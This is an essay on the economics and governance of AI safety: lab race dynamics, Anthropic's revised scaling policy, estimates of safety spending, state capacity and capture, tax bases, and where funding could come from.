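Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/µ. The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. In those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by d, so the expected cost is d/n. Teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal. That happens at

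s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives a number above 1. With µ set to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| Maximum enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team gains as much as before by skimping on precautions, while the expected harm from doing so falls. A team in a field of five would win only one time in five, so its own recklessness seldom decides the outcome. Greater enmity also makes the race more dangerous, because losing is then worse. A higher µ makes the race safer because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

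In the model, information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, moderate enmity and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to about 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if each also knows the other's. When both capabilities are known, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. This is awkward for evaluators such as METR, which publish what frontier AI models can do. Outside the model, though, the same information can help a regulator decide when to step in.

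Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Only the weaker teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak, so extra teams can make the race slightly safer when µ is high.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives every team the same enmity towards every other, assumes that teams have exact information, and goes straight to the final outcome instead of following the race over time. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators. Real labs release a new AI model every few months, and one that released a dangerous product could lose its customers long before anyone won. Teams in the model cannot share a safety method, so it describes a problem of steering and does not address the funding of public goods. It also contains no data, so its percentages show only the direction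 of each factor's effect.

The race in the model also does not depend on a profit motive. Two charities that each feared what the other would do with powerful AI would have a high e and cut corners just as companies do. Replacing companies with independent institutions would therefore not end a race unless the new institutions trusted each other more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A windfall clause might also help if rivals would share in the winner's profits.

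### Whether liability would be enough

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite the right to sue for harm as one way liberal societies correct markets. They add that AI may make harms easier to measure, and so to tax.

Liability works well for ordinary harms. If a faulty model loses a client $10 million, a court can make the developer pay, and the developer will then spend money to avoid such faults. Liability works much less well when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the lab can never pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only $5 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $5 billion on prevention, a hundredth of the expected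 damage.

The race model suggests a further limit to liability. In the model, the winner already loses everything if there is a disaster, but teams still cut corners because they also lose by coming second. A court that seized all of a company's assets after a disaster would therefore add nothing to the penalty the model already assumes. A tax that labs paid in advance, in proportion to the risk they took, would do more to discourage cutting corners, because they would owe it even if nothing went wrong.

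Neither liability nor a tax on harm would pay for research that every lab can use for free, as the earlier example of five labs showed.

### Anthropic's decision on pausing

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied pausing if the safeguards were not ready, which the race model predicts companies will find hard to do. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

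Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Slashdot, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators.

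Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This promise resembles the race model, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, until its own protections are at least as good. This resembles an offer to contribute to a shared project if everyone else does too.

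Karnofsky (2026), who led work on the new version, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund found the warning in a footnote of the previous version. They disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. A company that must pause once a model reaches a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has reached it. They also thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk of its models.

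Williams and Freund still saw drawbacks. The promise to pause had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have signaled to the world that the danger was serious. Other companies may now weaken their own promises. Anthropic could have set minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals without waiting for anyone else. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regard labs' safety promises as worthless.

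The episode is imperfect evidence that competition weakens commitments to safety. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals move ahead, has not yet arisen. The company was therefore predicting what it would do under pressure, and it has an interest in blaming its competitors. It also gave two reasons that would apply even to a monopolist. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible", according to a RAND report it quoted. Still, Anthropic will not promise to stop alone, even though it has a public purpose in its charter and a trust that elects most of its board. It is hard to expect such a promise from an ordinary company.

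By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy.

### What people spend on safety, and what they should spend

Published figures on safety spending are rough, partly because researchers disagree about what counts. Labs classify some work as safety even though it also makes models more capable, and outsiders can't easily check how labs divide their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compiles several figures of quite different kinds. The table adds an order-of-magnitude estimate for 2025.

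| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | OpenAI's pledge for work on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, out of the computing power it had secured so far |
| 2024 | At least a third | The share of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues said should go to safety and ethical use |
| 2025 | $100 to $1,000 on AI for every $1 on safety | Total AI spending, in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, against safety spending of about $100 million to $500 million, mostly grants |
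| 2026 | 5% on safety, 50% on capabilities, 45% on customers | The division of a lab's computing power that Gan assumes in a scenario |
| 2026 | At least 73% | The share of one lab's spending on computing power that did not go on serving paying customers |

Only the 2025 estimate and the 73% describe actual spending. The 73% includes research on both capabilities and safety, so it shows that a lab could move a lot of computing power to safety, but not how much safety research already uses. The 2025 estimate compares all AI spending, including data centres, with a safety figure made up mostly of grants, so it probably leaves out much of what labs themselves spend on safety. If labs really used 5% of their computing power for safety, their own spending could be several times what donors give.

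In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimated what the total should be, starting from Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. American agencies also value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

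In Jones's model, how much society should spend to reduce the risk depends on the product of three numbers. For a cautious estimate, he takes the risk to be 1% and values the rest of a person's life at 180 times a year's consumption. He also assumes that raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by at least 0.01%, which makes the third number 0.01. Multiplying the three gives spending of roughly 1.8% of GDP a year. The full model gives 15.8% with Jones's central assumptions and an average above 8% across many combinations of assumptions. In most of these combinations, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if people care nothing for future generations.

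One per cent of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year, some 600 to 3,000 times the 2025 estimate of safety spending worldwide. But Jones's answer depends heavily on how much risk the spending would remove. His central case assumes that half of the risk is removable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. His equations put the right amount to spend at zero if a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable part, or if the total risk is below roughly 0.25%. Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, and the model doesn't show that researchers could use $300 billion well.

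Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They found that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk of doom, even at the very low probabilities suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They infer that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". However, their calculation compares a risky future with one in which the payment removes the danger entirely, so it estimates what safety would be worth without establishing whether money could buy it.

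The gap is so large that the case for spending more holds even if the estimates are far off. If Jones's 1% were a hundred times too high, the right amount would still be about $3 billion a year, at least six times the 2025 estimate. But the labs' own unpublished spending could then make up the difference. The evidence supports the view that the world spends too little on safety, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

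Gan's model shows why labs might not close the gap by themselves. A lab can take computing power for safety from its customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays its next models. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the lab works at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. That loss looks small next to the reduction in risk, though both percentages follow from assumptions about risk that Gan does not try to verify. In the model, however, a regulator imposes the change. A lab that made it voluntarily would lose business for a benefit that everyone shared.

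### Moral public goods

Jones's calculation covers only what people would pay to protect themselves, but many people also want good outcomes for others, including people not yet born. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the logic of public goods to these wishes. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Reducing the risk of human extinction is partly a moral public good and partly an ordinary one, since people also want to survive.

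Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a million people who each care a thousand times more about their private projects than about a shared moral aim. In a money version of this example, each person has $1,000. A dollar someone spends on their own project is worth 1 point to them and nothing to anyone else. A dollar spent on the shared aim is worth a thousandth of a point to each of the million people, whoever spends it.

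If everyone spends on themselves, each person ends up with 1,000 points. If everyone gives to the shared aim, it receives $1 billion, and each person ends up with a million points. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they are as selfish as before.

But the agreement is hard to keep. Someone who holds back their $1,000 while the others give loses only 1 point from the shared aim and gains 1,000 points from their own project. Everyone has the same temptation, so unless they can bind one another, they each end up with only 1,000 points. In a market, each person decides separately, so the shared aim gets nothing.

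In this example, the agreement is worth making only if there are more than a thousand people, because each cares a thousand times more about private aims than about the shared one. Forethought therefore argues for spreading power widely, since one person who owned everything would spend it all on private projects. In a second example, with ten billion people and $100 trillion, the shared aim gets $99 trillion if wealth is evenly spread and people coordinate, but nothing if one person controls the money or people act separately.

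The result depends on people's preferences. In both examples, the last dollar someone spends on a private project is worth as much to them as the first. But many people today seem to give roughly a fixed share of their income to moral causes, whatever the price. Forethought acknowledges that such people would not give more even if an agreement made each dollar achieve much more. With some other preferences, spreading wealth more widely could reduce spending on shared aims.

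The argument supports the premise that markets underfund what people jointly want, but it gives less support for institutions separate from governments. Forethought notes that taxation is the method that has worked on a large scale. It favours a government that can tax people for shared aims they vote for, and also hopes that someone will invent good voluntary methods.

### Could AI make bargaining cheap enough?

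Goldstein and Salib, who defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, offer a more direct reply. They follow the economist Ronald Coase in treating externalities as failures to bargain. People who breathe polluted air could pay the polluter to stop, but finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost too much. AI could lower these transaction costs. If they fell to zero, people would bargain to an efficient result no matter who held the legal rights at the start. Goldstein and Salib call this condition the "Coasean singularity", a term they borrow.

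Suppose releasing a model early would earn a lab $50 million and impose an expected harm of $100 on each of a million people, or $100 million in total. If the law lets people refuse, the lab cannot afford to buy their consent, so it waits. If the law lets the lab go ahead, people could pay it $75 each to wait. The lab would receive $75 million instead of $50 million, and each person would be $25 better off than if it released the model. The lab waits in both cases, and the law determines only whether people have to pay it to do so.

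A million people have to pay, and each would prefer that the others do it. An AI agent that negotiates for free does not change this, and may even help its owner avoid paying by claiming convincingly that the owner does not mind the risk. Giving people the right to refuse creates the opposite problem. If early release were worth $150 million, it should go ahead with compensation, but each person could demand a large share of the gain in return for consent.

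Forethought's researchers had hoped that very advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work by lowering transaction costs and making promises more credible, but they concluded that free riding is surprisingly hard to escape. Technology might even create new ways to free ride. For example, people might be able to avoid paying for a shared aim by altering their own minds so that they no longer cared about it.

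Bargaining also leaves out people not yet born, who cannot pay a lab to wait, and poor people can offer little. Goldstein and Salib suggest that people who live much longer would give more weight to the distant future, but they admit this may not help the unborn.

Another difficulty is that Goldstein and Salib expect transaction costs to fall in the far future, after the transition. Lower transaction costs may help sooner where there are few parties, as when ten labs want to share the cost of a test. They help least with risks to everyone, which involve the most parties. Goldstein and Salib accept that markets will still need subsidies, patents or prizes to provide goods such as scientific discoveries, and they look to democratic governments to provide public goods.

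## Why governments may not do it either

Governments usually solve free riding by providing public goods such as street lights themselves, so anyone who expects them to fail with AI needs to explain why AI is different. Critics argue that law may be too slow, agencies may lack money and expertise, rival states may refuse to cooperate, and companies or rulers may shape policy to serve themselves. The most far-reaching worry is that a state that no longer needs its people's work will have less reason to serve them.

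### Slow laws

Legislatures usually take years to pass a major law, while labs release new models every few months. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes how this affected the European Union's AI Act. The first draft, in 2021, was modeled on product-safety law and regulated AI by its uses. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could be put to almost any use, so lawmakers had to make major revisions at the last minute.

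The United States moved faster, but its rules did not last. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025. The order also required little of companies. Developers training models above a certain size had to tell the government and share safety test results, but the order did not specify which tests to run. Hadfield, a legal scholar, thinks the technology is so complex, opaque and fast-moving that officials can hardly specify in detail what developers should do. These problems arose despite interest in AI among state legislators, who had introduced more than 1,000 bills on it by mid-2025.

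A more recent example is the US government's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in 2026 showed a sharp rise in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House set up a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Yet weeks after the release, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

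Governments can also legislate quickly after a shock. Watney points out that within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a large education programme. But governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They may respond well to AI's first major shock if it is survivable, but waiting for one is a poor plan if it could be catastrophic.

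Hadfield's own answer is to pass laws that don't have to predict the technology. In 2023, Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of frontier models. A developer would tell the government in confidence how large a model was, what data went into it, what tests the company had run and what risks it knew about. Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register before using it, much as employers check that a worker may legally take a job. If officials then discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and stop deployment without waiting for a new law.

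The register suggests that slow legislation is a weaker objection than it seems, because a legislature needs to act only once to give an agency powers that the agency can use within hours. But the legislature must still pass that law, and Hadfield notes that the United States has no register for AI, while China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

### Expertise and money

IFP, which wants Congress to expand the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates that the centre needs about $84 million a year. Its researchers listed the centre's official tasks, estimated the staff needed for each and budgeted about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads. The main tasks would cost $52 million, mostly for developing and running tests. Computing power, contractors and support staff make up the rest of the $84 million.

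| Annual funding | What it represents |
|---|---|
| About $15 million | What CAISI had in the 2026 financial year, partly from a loan |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a centre that could do all its tasks |
| $850 million | What the US would spend if it matched Britain's share of government spending |

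The gap is large for the centre but tiny for the government, since $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The United States can also find money for AI when it chooses to. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the country made this pledge in July 2026, although federal research funding overall was due to fall in 2027. The same amount would fund a fully equipped CAISI for almost sixty years.

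The centre has supporters in Washington. The White House's science director told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte put its needs at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. If the bill becomes law, Congress will still have to provide the money in a separate vote.

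By November, the centre had problems that a bigger budget would not solve. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. The centre is part of the Commerce Department. According to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI plan involve the department, which faces "immense institutional challenges" in carrying them out.

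Britain started from a similar position and did much better. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the safety institute model to a British taskforce set up in April 2023. By October 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030 and dozens of researchers, including some of the best in the field. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Canada had promised C$50 million for an institute, and the European Union had provided €46.5 million to set up its AI Office. The AI Office regulates the market, but the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers.

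Britain has funded some of the most useful public evidence on what frontier models can do. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers planned for likely threats, had its security reviewed and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do, not what the public could get it to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error had given the models some extra access.

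The institute published the result on 1 December 2026. By the next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their defences, which shows one advantage of doing such work inside government. But the speed of AI progress had surprised the institute too. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of the institute's older attack simulations.

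The contrast between the two countries counts against a general claim that governments cannot hire experts. The country with the much smaller budget built a capable institute in under three years, so the American shortfall reflects a choice, though American governments may keep making it.

Hadfield raises a harder problem, one that a larger salary budget would not solve. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, or test a medical device, and public science helps them predict how either will behave. But the companies that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them, protected by trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements, and few outsiders can afford to train a comparable model for research.

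Governments may lack information that AI companies hold, but they can order the companies to disclose it. An independent tester such as METR has to ask, and the company can refuse. This lack of information is therefore a reason to give governments more power over disclosure, but little reason to create a separate institution.

### Rivalry between states

Countries can free ride on safety research just as labs can. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would prevent $50 billion of expected damage, spread across countries in proportion to their GDP. A country with a quarter of world GDP would avoid $12.5 billion of damage, so it would gain even if it paid for everything. A country with 4% would avoid only $2 billion and would rather wait for someone else to pay.

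Like a dominant lab, the large country would still stop funding programmes too soon. It would turn down a second $10 billion programme that prevented $30 billion of damage, because its own share of the prevented damage would be only $7.5 billion.

Spending on the AI institutes does not fit this model well. Under the model, the country with the most to gain should pay the most, but the United States has spent far less than Britain in proportion to its budget. Domestic politics seems to explain this better than free riding on other countries. British ministers may have wanted early knowledge of dangerous models, influence over the companies or prestige, none of which Britain has to share. States may therefore supply some safety work for selfish reasons, as labs do.

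Rivalry between countries is a more serious obstacle to steering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that countries which keep people in charge of defence, economic planning and regulation may lose ground to countries that hand more of this work to AI. A government that slows its own labs risks falling behind rivals, just as a lab that pauses alone does. The Trump administration's AI plan reflects this reasoning. Its aims, as IFP summarises them, include maintaining American dominance in AI, and CAISI's tasks include promoting American standards abroad and assessing Chinese models.

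The record on nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other as much as any states do today, yet they agreed to test bans, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and a hotline between their capitals. Watney lists these achievements but adds that governments had about 25 years to build institutions for nuclear weapons and will probably have far less time for AI.

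An independent institution could help with funding, because a donor can consider benefits to people everywhere, while a finance minister answers to one country's taxpayers. But the institution can't sign a treaty or inspect a foreign data centre without permission.

### Capture by industry and abuse by rulers

Even with enough money and staff, a government regulator may come to act for the industry it regulates instead of the public. Economists call this capture. Suppose a safety rule would cost five labs $100 million each and be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having because its $1.5 billion benefit exceeds its $500 million cost. But each lab would spend up to $100 million to defeat it, while few people would give up an afternoon to defend a $5 benefit.

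AI worsens this ordinary imbalance because officials also depend on companies for information. The EU's AI Act lets industry-run standards bodies decide much of the detail, such as what a risk-management system must contain. Hadfield calls this a democratic deficit, since private companies decide how much risk the public should accept. This matters more for a new technology that could affect almost every economic activity than for food, where people understand the risks.

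Araujo and colleagues report a similar concern about the first safety institutes. Critics feared that the institutes' close work with industry would affect their impartiality. Some closeness is hard to avoid, since outsiders normally need a company's help to test a proprietary model with its safeguards switched off. Still, the British institute has published findings that its partners might have preferred to keep quiet. None of this proves that industry has captured the institutes, but it shows how that could happen without bribery.

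Political leaders can also use an agency for their own purposes. The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which concentrates more on national security and foreign AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, but ABC News found that CAISI's staff now report to the White House. This is more worrying, because a president could suppress an unwelcome result before the public heard of it.

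The more serious danger is that rulers will use AI to secure their own power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. AI systems under a ruler's control would not build rival power bases or object out of conscience. They could also watch far more people, and might let a government break up a protest before it grew.

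These dangers do support having some expert bodies that ministers cannot dismiss, but the same dangers apply to private institutions. A foundation funded by a lab's shares has a reason to be lenient with the lab, and its directors may be hard to remove. Goldstein and Salib stress that voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, without knowing the right policy in advance. Voters cannot remove the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

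### When a state no longer needs its people's work

Kulveit and colleagues think elections are only part of the reason states serve their people, and perhaps the smaller part. States have also needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. Historians have linked the spread of schooling and political rights to this need, because a modern economy requires educated workers and a large army requires willing soldiers. If AI takes over this work, a government can neglect its people and still be rich and well defended.

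Voters can lose influence over the state gradually, without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability. A ministry replaces some officials with AI because it is cheaper, and an army does the same because its rivals have. Each decision may be sensible on its own. Tax revenue comes to depend on AI companies' profits instead of people's wages. AI systems draft laws too complicated for most people to follow, and politicians rely on other AI systems to explain them. Elections continue, but they affect less and less of what the state does.

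Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying against laws that would slow the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could range from a rich society in which people have little influence to one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing such outcomes.

Drago and Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need a skilled population for revenue, so it gains less from building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to face the same incentive, with much higher stakes. *The Intelligence Curse*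 also explains that markets now have a reason to invest in people because people are both producers and consumers, but AI could remove that reason.

The evidence for both arguments is mostly historical analogy. No state has yet replaced most of its workers, and oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while the social systems around it erode. The objection has some force, because AI development depends on power grids, chip factories, courts and investors. If those began to fail, progress might stall before people had lost all their influence. But a state could keep the grid and the chip factories running while it neglected schools.

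Goldstein and Salib think human labour may keep its value. People may pay extra for services from other people, and even a worker who is worse than AI at everything can earn a living if the AI has more valuable things to do. These effects would delay or shrink the problem. They would not protect workers if people and AI systems competed for the same scarce land and energy, because the AI systems could outbid workers for what the workers need to live.

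### The erosion of the tax base

A government that wants to provide public goods may also find that its old taxes no longer pay for them. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines how this could happen in two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume what it produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, so less of what the economy produces reaches human consumers.

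Their model puts a ceiling on what a tax on labour can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and labour earns 60% of income, roughly its share in the United States over the past century, the ceiling is 46% of output. At a labour share of 30%, the ceiling is 26%, barely more than the 25% of GDP that all American taxes raise now, and reaching that ceiling would take a tax rate of 87%. At a labour share of 10%, the ceiling is under 10% of output.

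Korinek and Lockwood propose different taxes for each stage:

| | Main source of revenue | Taxes on AI that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Labour income, with support from consumption and capital | None needed |
| First stage: little human labour | Consumption, with support from capital | Taxes on AI and robot services that people buy for themselves |
| Second stage: AI systems absorb resources | Capital held by AI systems | Taxes on computing power and on robots that AI systems own |

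Economists usually advise against taxing the ordinary return on capital because this discourages saving and investment. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax consumption for as long as possible. They calculate that the United States could replace all its current taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%. They would also tax land and monopoly profits more heavily, since this need not discourage useful investment, though officials find such profits hard to identify. As preparation, they suggest public wealth funds, which would give governments income besides taxes.

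A consumption tax can raise little new money even at a high rate. If most people live on government payments, taxing what they buy only takes back part of what the government gave them. The new money has to come from people who own capital, when they spend it. If a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income, there is little spending to tax, and the economy is close to the second stage.

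Korinek and Lockwood compare second-stage taxation to harvesting a growing tree. A government that takes more of the AI systems' capital gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax is about 4% of the capital, the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future. Under another standard assumption about people's preferences, it is about 11%. Both figures apply only if a government can still collect the tax from a very powerful AI system.

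The two economists, one of whom has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, do not expect the tax system to collapse. They think current systems may be fairly well prepared, because many countries already have large consumption taxes and corporate income tax could become the basis for taxing AI systems. AI should also increase output enormously, so governments could collect a smaller share of it and still raise more money. Their argument shows that governments must change what they tax, but it does not show that governments will run out of money.

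A government could solve its budget problem by replacing lost income tax with a levy on a few AI companies. This may worsen the political problem, because the government would no longer depend on most of its people for revenue.

### Leaders who need many supporters

Goldstein and Salib reply that democratic leaders serve people because they need the people's votes. Their argument relies on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. A dictator may need a few generals, while an elected leader needs roughly half the voters. Leaders can reward supporters with private benefits, such as cash, or with public goods that everyone enjoys.

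Imagine a country of 10 million people with a budget of $1 billion. If the leader spends it all on public goods, each person gets benefits worth $300. If the leader pays it to supporters, the amount each receives depends on how many there are:

| Supporters needed | Cash for each supporter | Public goods for each supporter | Better for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $300 | Cash |
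| 1 million | $1,000 | $300 | Cash |
| 5 million | $200 | $300 | Public goods |

The leader switches to public goods once the coalition passes about 3.3 million people ($1 billion divided by $300), even if nobody is generous.

The calculation does not depend on who does the country's work. If machines produced the whole $1 billion, a leader who needed 5 million votes would still choose public goods. This is selectorate theory's direct answer to the intelligence curse, since a government can have no economic use for its people and still need their votes.

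Greater wealth could weaken the result somewhat. Suppose AI raises the budget to $10 billion. The first billion buys the most useful public goods, and each further billion spent on them adds only $150 to what everyone gets. The same billion in cash would give 5 million supporters $200 each, so the leader would spend the first billion on public goods and pay the other nine to supporters. The other half of the country would get only the public goods. That is unfair, but half the population would still share in the gains.

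More seriously, the theory takes the size of the coalition as given. A leader might prefer to cancel elections and rely on 1,000 armed backers. Suppose they want $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. In the original country, if people do all the work, a general strike might cut revenue from $1 billion to $50 million, and the leader couldn't pay the backers. If AI does 95% of the work and a strike stops only the rest, revenue falls only to $950 million. The leader can pay the backers and keep $850 million.

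Selectorate theory still applies after the loss of human labour as long as elections continue, but that loss makes elections easier to end. AI police and soldiers would make ending them even easier, because the leader would need fewer backers.

Goldstein and Salib argue that Kulveit and colleagues misapply the research on oil states. In the original theory, the government gets its money from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. If citizens own the AI, however, the government has to tax them, and citizens can threaten to shut down production just as workers can go on strike. Redistribution would also help ordinary people buy a share of the AI. They add that even if one company owned all of it, a majority could vote to seize the company or regulate it heavily.

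The threat to shut down production protects ordinary people only if ownership is broad. If five companies own nearly all the AI, the government depends on those five companies, and their owners could become the small coalition identified as a danger in selectorate theory. Seizing a company by vote works only while elections still decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib recognise that democratic politics might look very different with a single AI owned by the government, and their reply is weakest in that case.

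Goldstein and Salib also consider a theory that elites accepted democracy because they feared revolution. On this theory, the rich could break a promise to share wealth once the danger had passed, so giving poor people the vote made the promise credible. If AI made revolution impossible, elites would have less reason to keep the bargain. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons may also make citizens more dangerous to governments, and that AI agents might press demands of their own. Either could restrain a ruler, but a democracy that survived because its citizens could build terrible weapons would still be dangerous.

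Norway is the best real example of a government that still responds to voters despite having a large and mostly state-controlled oil industry. It had competitive elections long before it found oil, which suggests that a strong democracy can receive a great deal of unearned income and remain responsive. Today's democracies would enter the transition in a similar position. But Norway still needs its people to staff the rigs, the hospitals and the army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them.

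## Where the money could come from

People often propose three sources of money for a safe transition, in case markets and ordinary government budgets do not provide enough. One is a public fund for AI similar to Norway's, which invests the country's oil income in shares around the world. Another is gifts from the people and charities that own parts of frontier labs. The third is a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large.

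| Source | Possible size | When the money would arrive | What could go wrong | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts of AI fortunes | About $4 billion to $100 billion a year | Mostly from 2027 | Share prices fall, or donors delay or change their minds | Donors, many with shares in a lab |
| Windfall clause | Nothing at first, then possibly hundreds of billions a year | After AI has transformed the economy | Companies refuse to sign, find loopholes or refuse to pay | Whoever the contract names |
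| Public wealth fund | About $235 billion in assets for a tenth of Anthropic and OpenAI | Once a government has acquired the shares | Lawmakers never create the fund, or later ones raid it | Usually a government |

### Ransohoff's estimate

Much of the recent debate about AI giving started with *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added up three pools of money, using company valuations from May 2026.

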